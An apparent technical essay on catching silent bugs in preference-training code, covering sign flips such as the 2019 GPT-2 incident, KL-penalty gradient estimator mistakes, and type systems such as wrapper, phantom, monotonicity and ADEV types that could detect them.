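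None of these checks can catch an error involving a third format. verl, another reinforcement learning library, copies a sequence-level weight to every token, according to its *Rollout Correction* documentation. A ratio in that form fills a complete $(B, T)$ table with the right axes in the right order, so checks on shapes and axis names can't detect that the numbers have the wrong meaning.

### Errors with perfect shapes and axes

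Loss masks have the same property. A mask holds one entry per token, so its shape is the same whichever tokens it marks. The mask for GLM-5.3-Flash that left out the end-of-reply token had the correct shape. Of the 32 silent problems that Wen and colleagues found, 11 were wrong tokens or wrong masks, more than in any other category. An average with the wrong divisor also has the correct shape, because it is still a single number.

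The signature of the annotated DPO loss has this weakness. Its four tensor arguments all have the type `Tensor[[B]]`, so a caller can pass them in 24 different orders, and Pyrefly accepts every one. Four of the orders compute the correct loss, because the margin adds two of the log-probabilities and subtracts the other two, and the order within each pair doesn't matter. Another four reverse the sign of the margin, which trains the policy towards the rejected answers. The remaining 16 compute something else, such as a loss that falls when both answers become more likely.

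## Can types tell a reward from a loss, or a preferred answer from a rejected one?

A reward and a loss can have the same shape and axes and differ only in whether training should raise or lower them. The flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 project was a mistake of this kind.

### The GPT-2 sign flip

Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. They told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. A bug introduced while refactoring the code (reorganising it without intending to change what it computes) then flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

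OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account, and both documents suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line. With such a mechanism, any labeller could have stopped the training run. The suggestion implies that labellers were reading the model's output that night. When the team collected labels during training, some comparisons put two continuations from the original model beside two from the model in training, so the labels probably showed the problem hours before the researchers saw it.

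### Four combinations of signs

Correct training raises $r - \beta D$, where $r$ is the average reward and $D$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy. A bug can flip the sign of either term or both.

If the penalty still has the correct sign, the formula for the best policy from the DPO derivation applies, with $-r$ in place of $r$ if the reward has the wrong sign. In both cases the reference probability is a factor in the formula, so text that GPT-2 would almost never write stays rare. If the penalty has become a bonus, the formula no longer applies. The objective is then convex in the policy's probabilities, so its maximum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest value of $\pm r - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The term $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is large for text that the reference policy is very unlikely to produce.

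Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the model can give only three answers. A cheerful answer has reward 1 and a reference probability of almost 0.99. An explicit answer has reward −3 and a reference probability of 0.01. A string of gibberish has reward −1 and a reference probability of one in a million.

| What training raises | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|
| $r - \beta D$ (correct) | The cheerful answer, almost always |
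| $-r - \beta D$ | The explicit answer 97% of the time, the cheerful one 3% |
| $r + \beta D$ | Gibberish, always |
| $-r + \beta D$ | Gibberish, always |

With realistic numbers, the gibberish wins by a much larger margin. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the continuations were 24 tokens long. If the reference policy gives each token of a continuation a probability of 1 in 50,257, a policy that always writes that continuation has a divergence of about 260. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a walk-through of OpenAI's released code, gives a starting $\beta$ of 0.15, which makes the bonus about 39 points. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so the bonus would outweigh any reward.

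They also adjusted $\beta$ automatically in the sentiment runs, raising it by up to 2% per step whenever the divergence was above its target. When the term is a bonus, a model that drifts past the target therefore gets a larger bonus for drifting further.

### What OpenAI's account leaves out

Read literally, the account says that both the reward and the penalty were flipped, which would give the gibberish in the last row of the table. OpenAI got the second row instead. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the total, $r - \beta D$, which the paper calls the modified reward. The penalty would then have flipped twice, once on its own and once with the total, and ended up with the correct sign.

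Neither the paper nor the post shows the faulty line. A video script about the incident, which Writer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that somebody deleted one minus sign in code that both the penalty and the total used. A made-up example shows how that could work:

```python
def negate(x):
    return x                  # was: return -x

total = score + negate(beta * kl)
loss = negate(total)
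```

The loss is now `score + beta * kl`. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing $-r - \beta D$, so one missing minus sign produces the second row.

Minus signs are easy to lose because the conventions need so many. In the teaching code of RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, a single minus sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize, with the comment "negative because we minimize". Hugging Face's walk-through describes the KL term for each token as `beta * kl` and adds it to the score, but the formula in the paper subtracts it. In the walk-through's example, the last token has a score of 0.4 and a `kl` of 0.6351, so with $\beta = 0.15$ its reward is 0.495 as described and 0.305 by the paper's formula. The mistake is probably only in the prose, since Hugging Face's code closely reproduced OpenAI's learning curves.

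### Types that carry a meaning

A *wrapper type* gives existing data a new type that the type checker treats as distinct. `Reward` and `Loss` can both contain a tensor, but the checker will reject one where a function expects the other. Some language features enforce this more strictly than others. Python's `NewType` can declare `Reward` and `Loss` as subtypes of tensor. The checker then rejects a plain tensor where the code needs a `Reward`, but it still allows `reward - loss`, because tensors support subtraction. If each type is instead a small class that holds the tensor in a field and defines no arithmetic, the checker rejects the subtraction too.

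A *phantom type* has a parameter that appears in the type but not in the data. Daan Leijen and Erik Meijer used the idea in 1999 to build database queries in Haskell. Every query expression had the same untyped structure, and the parameter recorded whether the expression stood for a number or a truth value. The compiler could then reject nonsensical combinations. For preference training, the parameter can record which model produced a log-probability and which answer it belongs to.

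*Units of measure* add algebra to types, so dividing metres by seconds gives metres per second, and adding metres to seconds is an error. Andrew Kennedy worked out the theory in the 1990s, and Microsoft's language F# includes it. The standard example of a unit error is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read it as newton-seconds.

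In the objective above, $r$ is in reward points and $D$ is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, so $\beta$ has to be in points per nat. A compiler that checked these units would reject $r - D$, where $\beta$ is missing. But it would accept $r + \beta D$, where the sign is wrong, because that expression has the same unit as $r - \beta D$.

### A DPO loss with typed roles

The version below combines wrapper and phantom types. `M` stands for the model and `A` for the answer.

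```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
from torch import Tensor
from torch.nn.functional import logsigmoid

class Policy: ...
class Reference: ...
class Preferred: ...
class Rejected: ...

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Prob[M, A]:
    raw: Tensor

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class LogProb[M, A]:
    raw: Tensor

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Reward[A]:
    raw: Tensor

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Loss:
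    raw: Tensor

def log[M, A](p: Prob[M, A]) -> LogProb[M, A]:
    return LogProb(p.raw.log())

def implicit_reward[A](
    policy: LogProb[Policy, A],
    reference: LogProb[Reference, A],
    beta: float,
) -> Reward[A]:
    return Reward(beta * (policy.raw - reference.raw))

def preference_loss(
    preferred: Reward[Preferred],
    rejected: Reward[Rejected],
) -> Loss:
    return Loss(-logsigmoid(preferred.raw - rejected.raw))

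def dpo_loss(
    policy_w: LogProb[Policy, Preferred],
    policy_l: LogProb[Policy, Rejected],
    ref_w: LogProb[Reference, Preferred],
    ref_l: LogProb[Reference, Rejected],
    beta: float,
) -> Loss:
    return preference_loss(
        implicit_reward(policy_w, ref_w, beta),
        implicit_reward(policy_l, ref_l, beta),
    )
```

The four log-probabilities now have four different types, so the type checker accepts only one of their 24 possible orders. Three of the rejected orders would have computed the correct loss, but this is a minor drawback.

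The checker also catches mistakes inside `dpo_loss`. If a programmer pairs `policy_w` with `ref_l`, the result isn't a reward for the preferred answer, so `preference_loss` doesn't accept it. The checker also reports an error if the programmer swaps the policy and the reference policy, or passes a probability without converting it with `log`. If the training loop accepts only a `Loss`, nobody can pass it a reward by accident.

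Ordinary libraries make none of these distinctions. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* shows a DPO loss for fine-tuning language models that takes four plain tensors and returns the losses, the rewards of the preferred answers and the rewards of the rejected ones, also as plain tensors. A caller who mixes up these outputs and tries to train on a reward will get a crash, but only because torchtune detaches the rewards from the gradient computation. Nothing similar protects the inputs of PyTorch's *get_rewards_ppo*, a torchtune function that combines scores with the KL penalty. It takes the log-probabilities of the policy and of the reference policy as neighbouring arguments with the same type and shape. Swapping them turns the penalty into a bonus (the third row of the table), an error that the `Policy` and `Reference` tags would catch.

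The types above also rule out some correct code. torchtune computes the same margin in a different order. It first subtracts the rejected answer's log-probability from the preferred one's for each model, and then subtracts the two results. To allow this, somebody would have to declare another type for the intermediate values, and do so again for every other legitimate rearrangement.

### Types that track rising and falling

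Type checking would still not catch a missing minus sign in `preference_loss`. The function would return a valid `Loss` containing a tensor with the wrong meaning.

*Monotonicity types* record which way a function's output can move when an input rises. A function is *monotone* in an input if raising the input never lowers the output, and *antitone* if raising the input never raises the output. Clancy, Miller and Meiklejohn, in *Monotonicity Types*, designed a small language in which a function's type marks each input with ↑ (monotone), ↓ (antitone) or ? (no guarantee). They intended it for data copied across several machines, where monotone operations let the copies come to agree without constant coordination.

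Their checker works out the mark for a whole expression from the marks of its parts. Two antitone steps in a row make a monotone one. Icard and Moss use the same rule in *A Complete Calculus of Monotone and Antitone Higher-Order Functions* to reason about words such as "every" and "no". If a variable affects the result through both a monotone and an antitone route, the mark is "?". Subtraction is monotone in its first input and antitone in its second, and Arntzenius's *Type inference for monotonicity* shows how to write that as a type.

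These rules are enough for `preference_loss`. The preferred reward is the first input of the subtraction (↑), then comes the log-sigmoid (↑), then the minus sign (↓), so the loss is antitone in the preferred reward. The rejected reward is the second input of the subtraction (↓), and the final minus reverses that again, so the loss is monotone in it. A programmer could declare the result as

$$\texttt{Loss}[\downarrow \text{preferred},\ \uparrow \text{rejected}]$$

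and the checker would reject the function if the minus were missing or the two rewards were the wrong way round.

This only requires that the loss never rise as the preferred answer's score rises, so a loss that always equals 42 passes. So does a function with both mistakes at once, $\log \sigma(r_l - r_w)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. It changes in the right direction with each reward, but it's a bad loss because, unlike DPO, it gives a pair more weight as the policy ranks it better, and its value can fall without limit. In the worked example with a margin of 3, the weight would be 0.574 instead of DPO's 0.426.

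For some objectives, it would be wrong to declare that the loss must fall as the answer gets better. The loss in the RLHF Book lecture is minus the *advantage* (the reward compared with the batch average) times the log-probability of the answer. If the log-probability is −2, the loss is 2 with an advantage of 1 and 4 with an advantage of 2. The loss rises as the answer gets better, but the code is correct because only the gradient of this loss is meaningful. A checker that required the loss to fall would reject this code.

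There is also a gap between these languages and training code. The one by Clancy and colleagues has only truth values and natural numbers as basic data. Multiplication of natural numbers is monotone in both inputs, but this no longer holds when an input can be negative, so even multiplying by $\beta$ needs a guarantee that $\beta$ isn't negative.

### Would any of this have caught the 2019 bug?

Wrapper types alone probably wouldn't have prevented the bug. The type checker would have stopped the refactor from sending a reward straight to the optimiser without converting it to a loss, but that mistake would explain only the flipped total, not the flipped KL penalty inside it. A typed version of the code would have one function that combines the score with the KL term into a `Reward`, and another that turns the `Reward` into a `Loss`. Each function needs a minus sign, but its types are the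 same with or without one. If the deleted minus sign was in a shared helper, as Writer guesses, the code would have passed the type checker.

The types would still have helped somewhat by confining the conversions to two short functions. A reviewer would have known to check the sign there, and a small test would have been easy to write, whereas in untyped code the minus sign can be anywhere.

Monotonicity types do better on the made-up example. The programmer declares that the loss falls with the score and rises with the KL term. After the deletion, the loss is `score + beta * kl`. It still rises with the KL term, because that term's two errors cancelled, but it now rises with the score too, so the checker rejects the code. This works only if the checker analyses the body of `negate`. Clancy and colleagues state the monotonicity marks of built-in operations without proving them, and Icard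 and Moss's soundness result also assumes that the basic functions behave as marked. If `negate` were one of these trusted functions, marked ↓ for decreasing, the checker would miss the bug.

The declaration also couldn't cover the whole computation. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's code divides the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation. Every reward then affects the result both directly and through the divisor, so the mark becomes "?". The programmer would have to check the steps before and after the division separately.

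### Ways around the types

The easiest way to bypass the types is to use the `raw` field. PyTorch's functions work on tensors, so typed code has to unwrap its values to compute anything, and the type checker accepts `Loss(reward.raw)`, which turns a reward into a loss with the wrong sign. A team can forbid `raw` outside a few files, but reviewers or a separate tool must enforce that rule.

Wrong settings are harder to catch because they look like ordinary numbers. torchtune's DPO loss has a `label_smoothing` option for preference labels that may be wrong. If it is set to $\varepsilon$, the code adds $1 - \varepsilon$ times the normal loss to $\varepsilon$ times the loss with the answers swapped. At $\varepsilon = 1$ only the swapped loss is left, and a negative `beta` has the same effect. The constructor doesn't check for either. A user who thinks the option means confidence in the labels,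 and enters 0.9 instead of 0.1, gets a loss whose minimum is at a margin of about −22 when $\beta = 0.1$. The policy then learns to favour the rejected answers, even though every type is correct.

A special type for the option, whose constructor rejects values of 0.5 or more, would stop this at run time. Monotonicity types can't distinguish the sensible setting from the disastrous one. The smoothed loss adds a term that falls with the margin to one that rises, so its mark is "?" in both cases.

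Another setting can change what a number means. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists several preference losses that the user selects with a text string. If the string is "hinge", `beta` becomes the reciprocal of the margin, so a value of 0.1 sets a margin of 10. If it is "exo_pair", `label_smoothing` must be greater than zero, although zero is the normal value for DPO. A separate settings class for each loss, with its own names and limits, could express these differences, which a type for `beta` alone can't.

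Finally, the tags `Preferred` and `Rejected` are correct only if the line that attaches them, usually in the data loader, puts them on the right answers. In the GPT-2 project, each record held a prompt, four continuations and a number from 0 to 3 for the one the labeller chose. If a labelling tool had counted from 1 to 4 instead, the loader would have marked the continuation after the chosen one as preferred, and failed only on a 4. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, where higher is better. In a ranking 1 is best, so a loader that confused the two would reverse the preferences. If the two answers in a pair are swapped in the file, the loader swaps their tags and `dpo_loss` trains the policy towards the rejected answer. This causes no type error, so someone has to read some of the pairs to find the mistake.

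## Does the computed gradient belong to the stated objective?

Code can compute an objective's value correctly, with no shape or type errors, and still give the optimiser the wrong gradient. This can happen when the objective is an average over random samples, as it always is in reinforcement learning, because the policy generates the answers it learns from. Changing the parameters then changes both the number the code computes for each answer and how often the policy gives that answer.

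*Automatic differentiation*, the part of PyTorch or JAX that derives gradients from code, tracks only the first effect. It differentiates every line correctly, but a sampled token is just an integer by the time the loss uses it, and nothing in the later code records that the policy could have chosen a different one.

### The two parts of the gradient

Suppose a program draws a sample $x$ with probability $p_\theta(x)$ and then computes a loss $f_\theta(x)$. The objective is the average loss, $\sum_x p_\theta(x) f_\theta(x)$. The product rule splits its gradient into a sum with the derivative of $f$ and a sum with the derivative of $p$. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, both sums are averages over samples:

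$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)]}_{\text{path-wise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)]}_{\text{score-function}}$$

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) builds its whole method on this formula. Automatic differentiation with fixed samples gives the path-wise part. The score-function part accounts for the change in the samples' probabilities. For the reward term in policy training, only the score-function part matters, because the reward of a given answer doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. That is why the loss in the RLHF Book lecture multiplies an advantage by a log-probability.

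Lew, Huot and colleagues (2023), in *ADEV*, give a small example of what goes wrong when half the formula is missing. A program flips a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$. Heads gives a loss of 0, and tails gives a loss of $-\theta/2$, which is a gain. Raising $\theta$ makes tails more valuable but rarer. The expected loss is

$$(1-\theta)\cdot\left(-\frac{\theta}{2}\right) = \frac{\theta^2-\theta}{2}$$

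and its minimum is −0.125, at $\theta = 0.5$.

Automatic differentiation gives 0 after heads and −1/2 after tails, which averages to $-(1-\theta)/2$. This is negative for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so the optimiser raises $\theta$ straight past 0.5 towards 1, where tails never comes up and the expected loss is back to 0. The score-function part would have stopped it. The log-probability of tails is $\log(1-\theta)$, with derivative $-1/(1-\theta)$, so this part is

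$$(1-\theta)\cdot\left(-\frac{\theta}{2}\right)\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{1-\theta}\right) = \frac{\theta}{2}$$

The two parts add up to $\theta - 1/2$, which is zero at 0.5, as it should be.

### A KL penalty with no effect

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe the same error in code for the KL penalty. The divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so code has to estimate it from samples. Three estimates are in common use, two of them from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the 2015 paper:

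- *plain* (often called k1): $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$
- *squared* (k2): $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)^2$
- *variance-reduced* (k3): $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$

DeepSeek's formula for GRPO uses the variance-reduced estimate. Its extra term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$, averages to zero over the policy's answers, so it doesn't change the estimate's average, and it usually reduces the noise. The squared estimate is biased, but only slightly when the two models are similar.

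A popular way to implement the penalty is to add $\beta$ times one of these to the loss and differentiate. That gives only the path-wise part, and the result depends on the estimate:

- The derivative of the plain estimate is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Its average is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. The penalty has no effect except to add noise.
- The derivative of the variance-reduced estimate averages to $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$. The ratio turns an average over the policy's answers into one over the reference policy's answers, and the result is the gradient of the reversed divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.
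- The derivative of the squared estimate is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. This is exactly the score-function part for the plain estimate, so it averages to the correct gradient.

In an example with two possible answers, A and B, the policy gives A with probability 0.8 and the reference policy gives it with probability 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193, and its derivative with respect to the policy's probability of A is $\log(0.8/0.5) - \log(0.2/0.5) = \log 4$, or 1.386. The derivative of the policy's log-probability is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ for A and $-1/0.2 = -5$ for B. For the plain estimate, these average to $0.8 \times 1.25 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0$. The variance-reduced estimate multiplies them by −0.625 and −2.5 before averaging, which gives 1.875.

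A team can also treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract it from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2. Policy training then computes only the score-function part of the gradient.

| Estimate | Average value (true: 0.193) | Gradient if placed in the loss (true: 1.386) | If placed in the reward | If placed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.193 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
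| Variance-reduced | 0.193 | 1.875 | −0.489 | 1.386 |
| Squared | 0.172 | 1.386 | −0.309 | 1.077 |

A positive gradient means that the penalty pushes the policy's 0.8 back towards 0.5. With the variance-reduced estimate in the reward, the gradient is negative, so the penalty pushes the policy further from 0.5, much as a penalty with a flipped sign would.

The plain estimate has the right average value wherever the code puts it, so a team that places it in the loss will log a correct KL divergence throughout the run while the penalty does nothing. The usual gradient test also misses this bug. It nudges a parameter, recomputes the loss on the same samples and compares the change with the gradient, which checks only the path-wise part of the gradient.

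With the squared estimate in the loss, the computed gradient is the correct gradient of the KL divergence, but only because two errors cancel. The estimate is biased, and half its gradient is missing. Adding the missing half would give 1.077, the correct gradient of a slightly different objective.

### What the reversed penalty allows

Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the reference policy, so the reversed penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental, because it comes entirely from a term meant to reduce noise. If a programmer multiplies that term by $\lambda$, the estimate stays unbiased but the penalty becomes $\lambda$ times as strong.

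The two penalties lead to different policies when combined with a reward. Suppose that $\beta = 0.2$ and that a reward model wrongly gives a reward of 1 to an odd answer that the reference policy writes once in 1,000 tries, and 0 to every other answer. The best policy gives the odd answer 13% of the time under the intended penalty and 80% of the time under the reversed one. The intended penalty averages over the policy's answers, so it rises quickly as the policy gives the odd answer more often. The reversed penalty averages over the reference policy's answers, which almost never include it. This is bad for alignment because the penalty is meant to prevent overrated answers like this one.

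Raising $\beta$ to about 0.88 would bring the reversed penalty back to 13% in this example. Teams usually choose $\beta$ by trial and error, so tuning can partly hide the mistake.

### From one token to a whole answer

The formulas above treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers the policy writes. Most code estimates the penalty for each token separately and adds up the gradients. Even if each gradient is correct, the sum leaves out the effect of each token on later tokens.

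Suppose the first token is A or B, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After A, the models' predictions are identical, and after B, their next-token distributions differ by a divergence of 2. The divergence over the whole answer is then 1, and lowering the policy's probability of B would reduce it. The derivative of the whole-answer divergence with respect to that probability is 2, but the per-token gradient for the first token is 0 because both models give that token the same distribution.

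The remedy is to multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. Log-ratios of earlier tokens can be left out because the current token can't affect them, and dropping them makes the estimate less noisy.

Code that applies the penalty to each token computes only part of the gradient of the whole-answer penalty, but that part may be all the team wanted. A specification therefore has to state whether the penalty applies to tokens or to whole answers.

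### Which projects have the problem, and the repairs

Tang and Munos say these errors might affect TRL, the Allen Institute for AI's training code Open Instruct, the published pseudocode for GRPO, and later papers that borrow from that pseudocode. They also cite the GPT-2 project by Ziegler and colleagues as an example of differentiating the estimate. That seems to be a mistake, because that project's paper subtracts the plain estimate from the reward, which gives the correct gradient.

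A short code change can correct the gradient. One option is to multiply the log-probability by the log-ratio, with the log-ratio held constant during automatic differentiation. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead multiplies the variance-reduced estimate by a ratio that equals 1 but whose derivative is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which adds the missing score-function term to the gradient without changing the value. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the variance-reduced estimate for the value and the squared estimate for the gradient.

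The importance ratio in DeepSeek's formula has the same effect. It equals 1 when the old and current policies are the same, and its derivative is the missing term. TRL's later default includes this ratio, so it also corrects the per-token gradient if the code differentiates through the ratio instead of treating it as a constant.

A gradient that is correct on average can still be too noisy to use. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. This takes no extra computation, because the model has already produced those probabilities. The paper proves that this estimate is never noisier than the plain one. The variance-reduced estimate, which uses the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, has no such guarantee. That ratio has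 no upper limit, and the estimate's variance was sometimes unbounded in the paper's experiments with GPT-2. Training with the paper's version of the gradient varied less from run to run and more often gave the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

### How much the error matters in training

Tang and Munos began with policies that choose among 100 answers, few enough to compute the exact gradient. They repeated each experiment 100 times, using four samples per update. When they trained on the penalty alone, differentiating the plain estimate made the divergence grow, probably because the noise moved the parameters at random. Differentiating the variance-reduced estimate lowered the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, runs with the correct gradient ended closer to the best policy as the number of samples rose. Runs with the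 variance-reduced estimate levelled off further away because they were approaching the best policy for the reversed penalty.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. Differentiating the plain estimate gave the worst trade-off between reward and divergence, as expected for a penalty with no effect. The reversed and correct gradients gave about the same reward at any given divergence. They attribute this to the policy staying near the reference policy, where the two divergences nearly coincide. The example with two answers supports this. If the policy gives answer A with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8, both gradients are 0.040, but at 0.99 they are 4.6 and 49.5.

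To compare the gradients when the two models are far apart, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence alone. The correct per-token gradient lowered the divergence and whole-answer gradients lowered it faster, but the variance-reduced estimate barely lowered it.

*A Comedy of Estimators* compares four of the placements in the table above. It trains Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1 and fresh samples for every update.

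| Estimate and placement | Expected gradient, whole answers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| Plain, in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| Variance-reduced, in the reward | Correct minus the reversed per-token gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| Variance-reduced, in the loss | Reversed, token by token | Stable |

The correct setting scored higher than the other stable one. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's average relative gains were 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the sciences.

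Some of these gains may come from a weaker penalty instead of a more accurate gradient, because the comparison holds $\beta$ fixed. The same $\beta$ can restrain a policy more under one penalty than under the other, and in these experiments a smaller $\beta$ generally gave higher scores. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the best run had no KL penalty. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing the two gradients at equal divergence, and they found no clear difference for a policy near its reference.

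The reversed gradient probably does little harm in short runs that stay near the reference policy, and none when the penalty is off, as it is by default in TRL. It matters more in long runs with a flawed reward model, where the policy has time to move away from the reference and an incentive to do so. A plain estimate in the loss is worse however far the policy is from the reference, because the team believes it has a safeguard when it has none.

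### Deriving the gradient from the objective

A programmer who writes down the objective shouldn't have to choose the correct half of its gradient by hand. Schulman and colleagues solved much of this problem in 2015. They represent a computation as a *stochastic computation graph*, in which some nodes compute a value and others draw a sample. For any such graph, they prove a formula for the gradient of the expected cost. The formula adds the path-wise terms to a score-function term for each sampling node that the parameters affect. Each score-function term is multiplied by all the costs that depend on that node's sample. They also give a *surrogate loss*, which yields this gradient under ordinary automatic differentiation. Treating the KL estimate as a cost in such a graph gives both parts of its gradient.

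*DiCE* (2018) points out that the surrogate loss treats the sampled costs as fixed numbers. This cuts their connection to the parameters, so differentiating the loss a second time can give a wrong second derivative. *DiCE* and the later system Storchastic replace it with losses that remain correct when differentiated repeatedly. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) describes how Storchastic's loss gives unbiased derivatives of any order with a standard library. But Lew and colleagues note that Storchastic can fail on programs with ordinary Python `if` statements, because it runs many samples through the code at once.

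ADEV, built by Lew and colleagues, starts from the program instead of a graph. In a probabilistic programming language, the *semantics*, or formal meaning, of a program that makes random choices is a probability distribution over its outputs. The average output is then a well-defined function of the parameters, which makes it possible to prove that another program computes its derivative. ADEV rewrites the original program into a new one that also makes random choices and whose average output is provably the derivative of the original's average.

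The rewriting replaces each number that depends on a parameter with a pair, the number and its derivative. Ordinary operations such as multiplication follow the usual rules of calculus. Sampling operations come in different versions, each with its own rule, and the programmer can choose between them. For a coin flip, the `ENUM` version runs the rest of the program for both outcomes and weights the results by their probabilities. The `REINFORCE` version runs it for one sampled outcome and adds the score-function term. Both give the same derivative on average, which is $\theta - 1/2$ in the coin example, but `ENUM` takes more computation and produces less noise.

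The proof defines a correct derivative for every type in the language and shows that each basic operation preserves correctness, so every program built from those operations does too. Someone who adds a new sampling operation has to prove only that operation correct. The proof is an ordinary mathematical one, whereas the proof of unbiased gradients for Certigrad, an earlier machine-learning system, was checked by computer.

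If a programmer using such a language wrote the KL penalty as the average of the plain estimate over the policy's answers, the gradient in the two-answer example would be 1.386. The variance-reduced estimate would give the same gradient. The squared estimate would give 1.077, because its average isn't the KL divergence and ADEV differentiates the objective as written.

### Types for smoothness, and the conditions of the proof

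Some ways of estimating a gradient work only if the program uses the sample smoothly. Suppose a program draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and returns 1 if $x \le 3$ and 0 otherwise. Its average output is the probability that $x \le 3$, which changes smoothly with $\theta$. The score-function method estimates that change correctly. The pathwise method writes $x$ as $\theta$ plus noise and differentiates the program's output. But the output is always 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the estimated gradient is zero even though $\theta$ affects the average.

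ADEV's type checker catches this by distinguishing two types of real number. A program must use values of type $\mathbb{R}$ smoothly but may compare values of type $\mathbb{R}^*$ with a threshold. It can convert $\mathbb{R}^*$ to $\mathbb{R}$ but not the reverse. The checker accepts the comparison for the score-function version of the normal distribution, which returns an $\mathbb{R}^*$, but rejects it for the path-wise version, which returns an $\mathbb{R}$.

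The theorem also requires that the average exist for every value of the parameter, and that the derivative inside the average be *locally dominated*. This means that near each parameter value, the derivative's size stays below some function with a finite integral, so the derivative and the average can be exchanged. ADEV produces the exact expression to check, but the user has to check it. Local domination always holds when a program samples only from finite lists of options. A language model picks each token from a finite vocabulary, so with a limit on answer length, this condition shouldn't be an obstacle to preference training.

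Other limits matter more for large models. The proof assumes exact real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding errors. It also doesn't cover general recursion, and one recursive program that almost always stops becomes one that never stops if the user chooses `ENUM`. The type checker rejects some programs whose gradients would be correct, including some that use ReLU, a common neural network function with a kink at zero. The original ADEV uses *forward-mode* differentiation, which needs more computation as the number of parameters grows, and this rules it out for models with billions of parameters.

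Becker, Lew and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference*, removed the last of these limits. Their system, genjax.vi, runs on GPUs and uses *reverse-mode* differentiation, as ordinary neural-network training does. It is built for variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. The standard objective for variational inference includes the average of $\log q - \log p$ over samples from $q$, which has the same form as the KL penalty. Existing languages such as Pyro offer a fixed set of objectives, each with its own hand-written gradient code. In genjax.vi, users write the objective as a program and label each sampling operation with a gradient method, and the system derives the gradient.

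Becker and colleagues report little slowdown compared with hand-written code, and some of their new gradient estimators reached better solutions than Pyro's. This is good evidence that the approach is practical for neural networks. They tested it on deep generative models such as Attend-Infer-Repeat, an image model, so it is unclear how well it would work in language-model training, where separate systems often generate the answers and update the policy.

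### Gradients that are wrong on purpose

One objection is that practitioners often don't want an unbiased gradient. PPO and GRPO, which developed from it, *clip* the importance ratio. Once an update has changed a token's probability by a set amount, often about 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient. This biases the gradient of the expected reward, but it prevents a single batch from changing the policy too much. ADEV's type checker would reject the clipped loss as written, because clipping compares the ratio, which depends on the parameters, with a threshold.

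Training on stale samples is another deliberate compromise. Large training systems save time by generating new answers while the policy is still learning from earlier ones, so the new answers come from a slightly older policy. An exact correction for a whole answer multiplies the importance ratios of all its tokens. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and each ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and that answer dominates the batch. Developers therefore correct each token separately, or don't correct the penalty at all. *A Comedy of Estimators* describes all four of its placements as biased in this setting. Yet in its tests with stale samples, the two placements that had been stable before remained stable, while training without a penalty was unstable.

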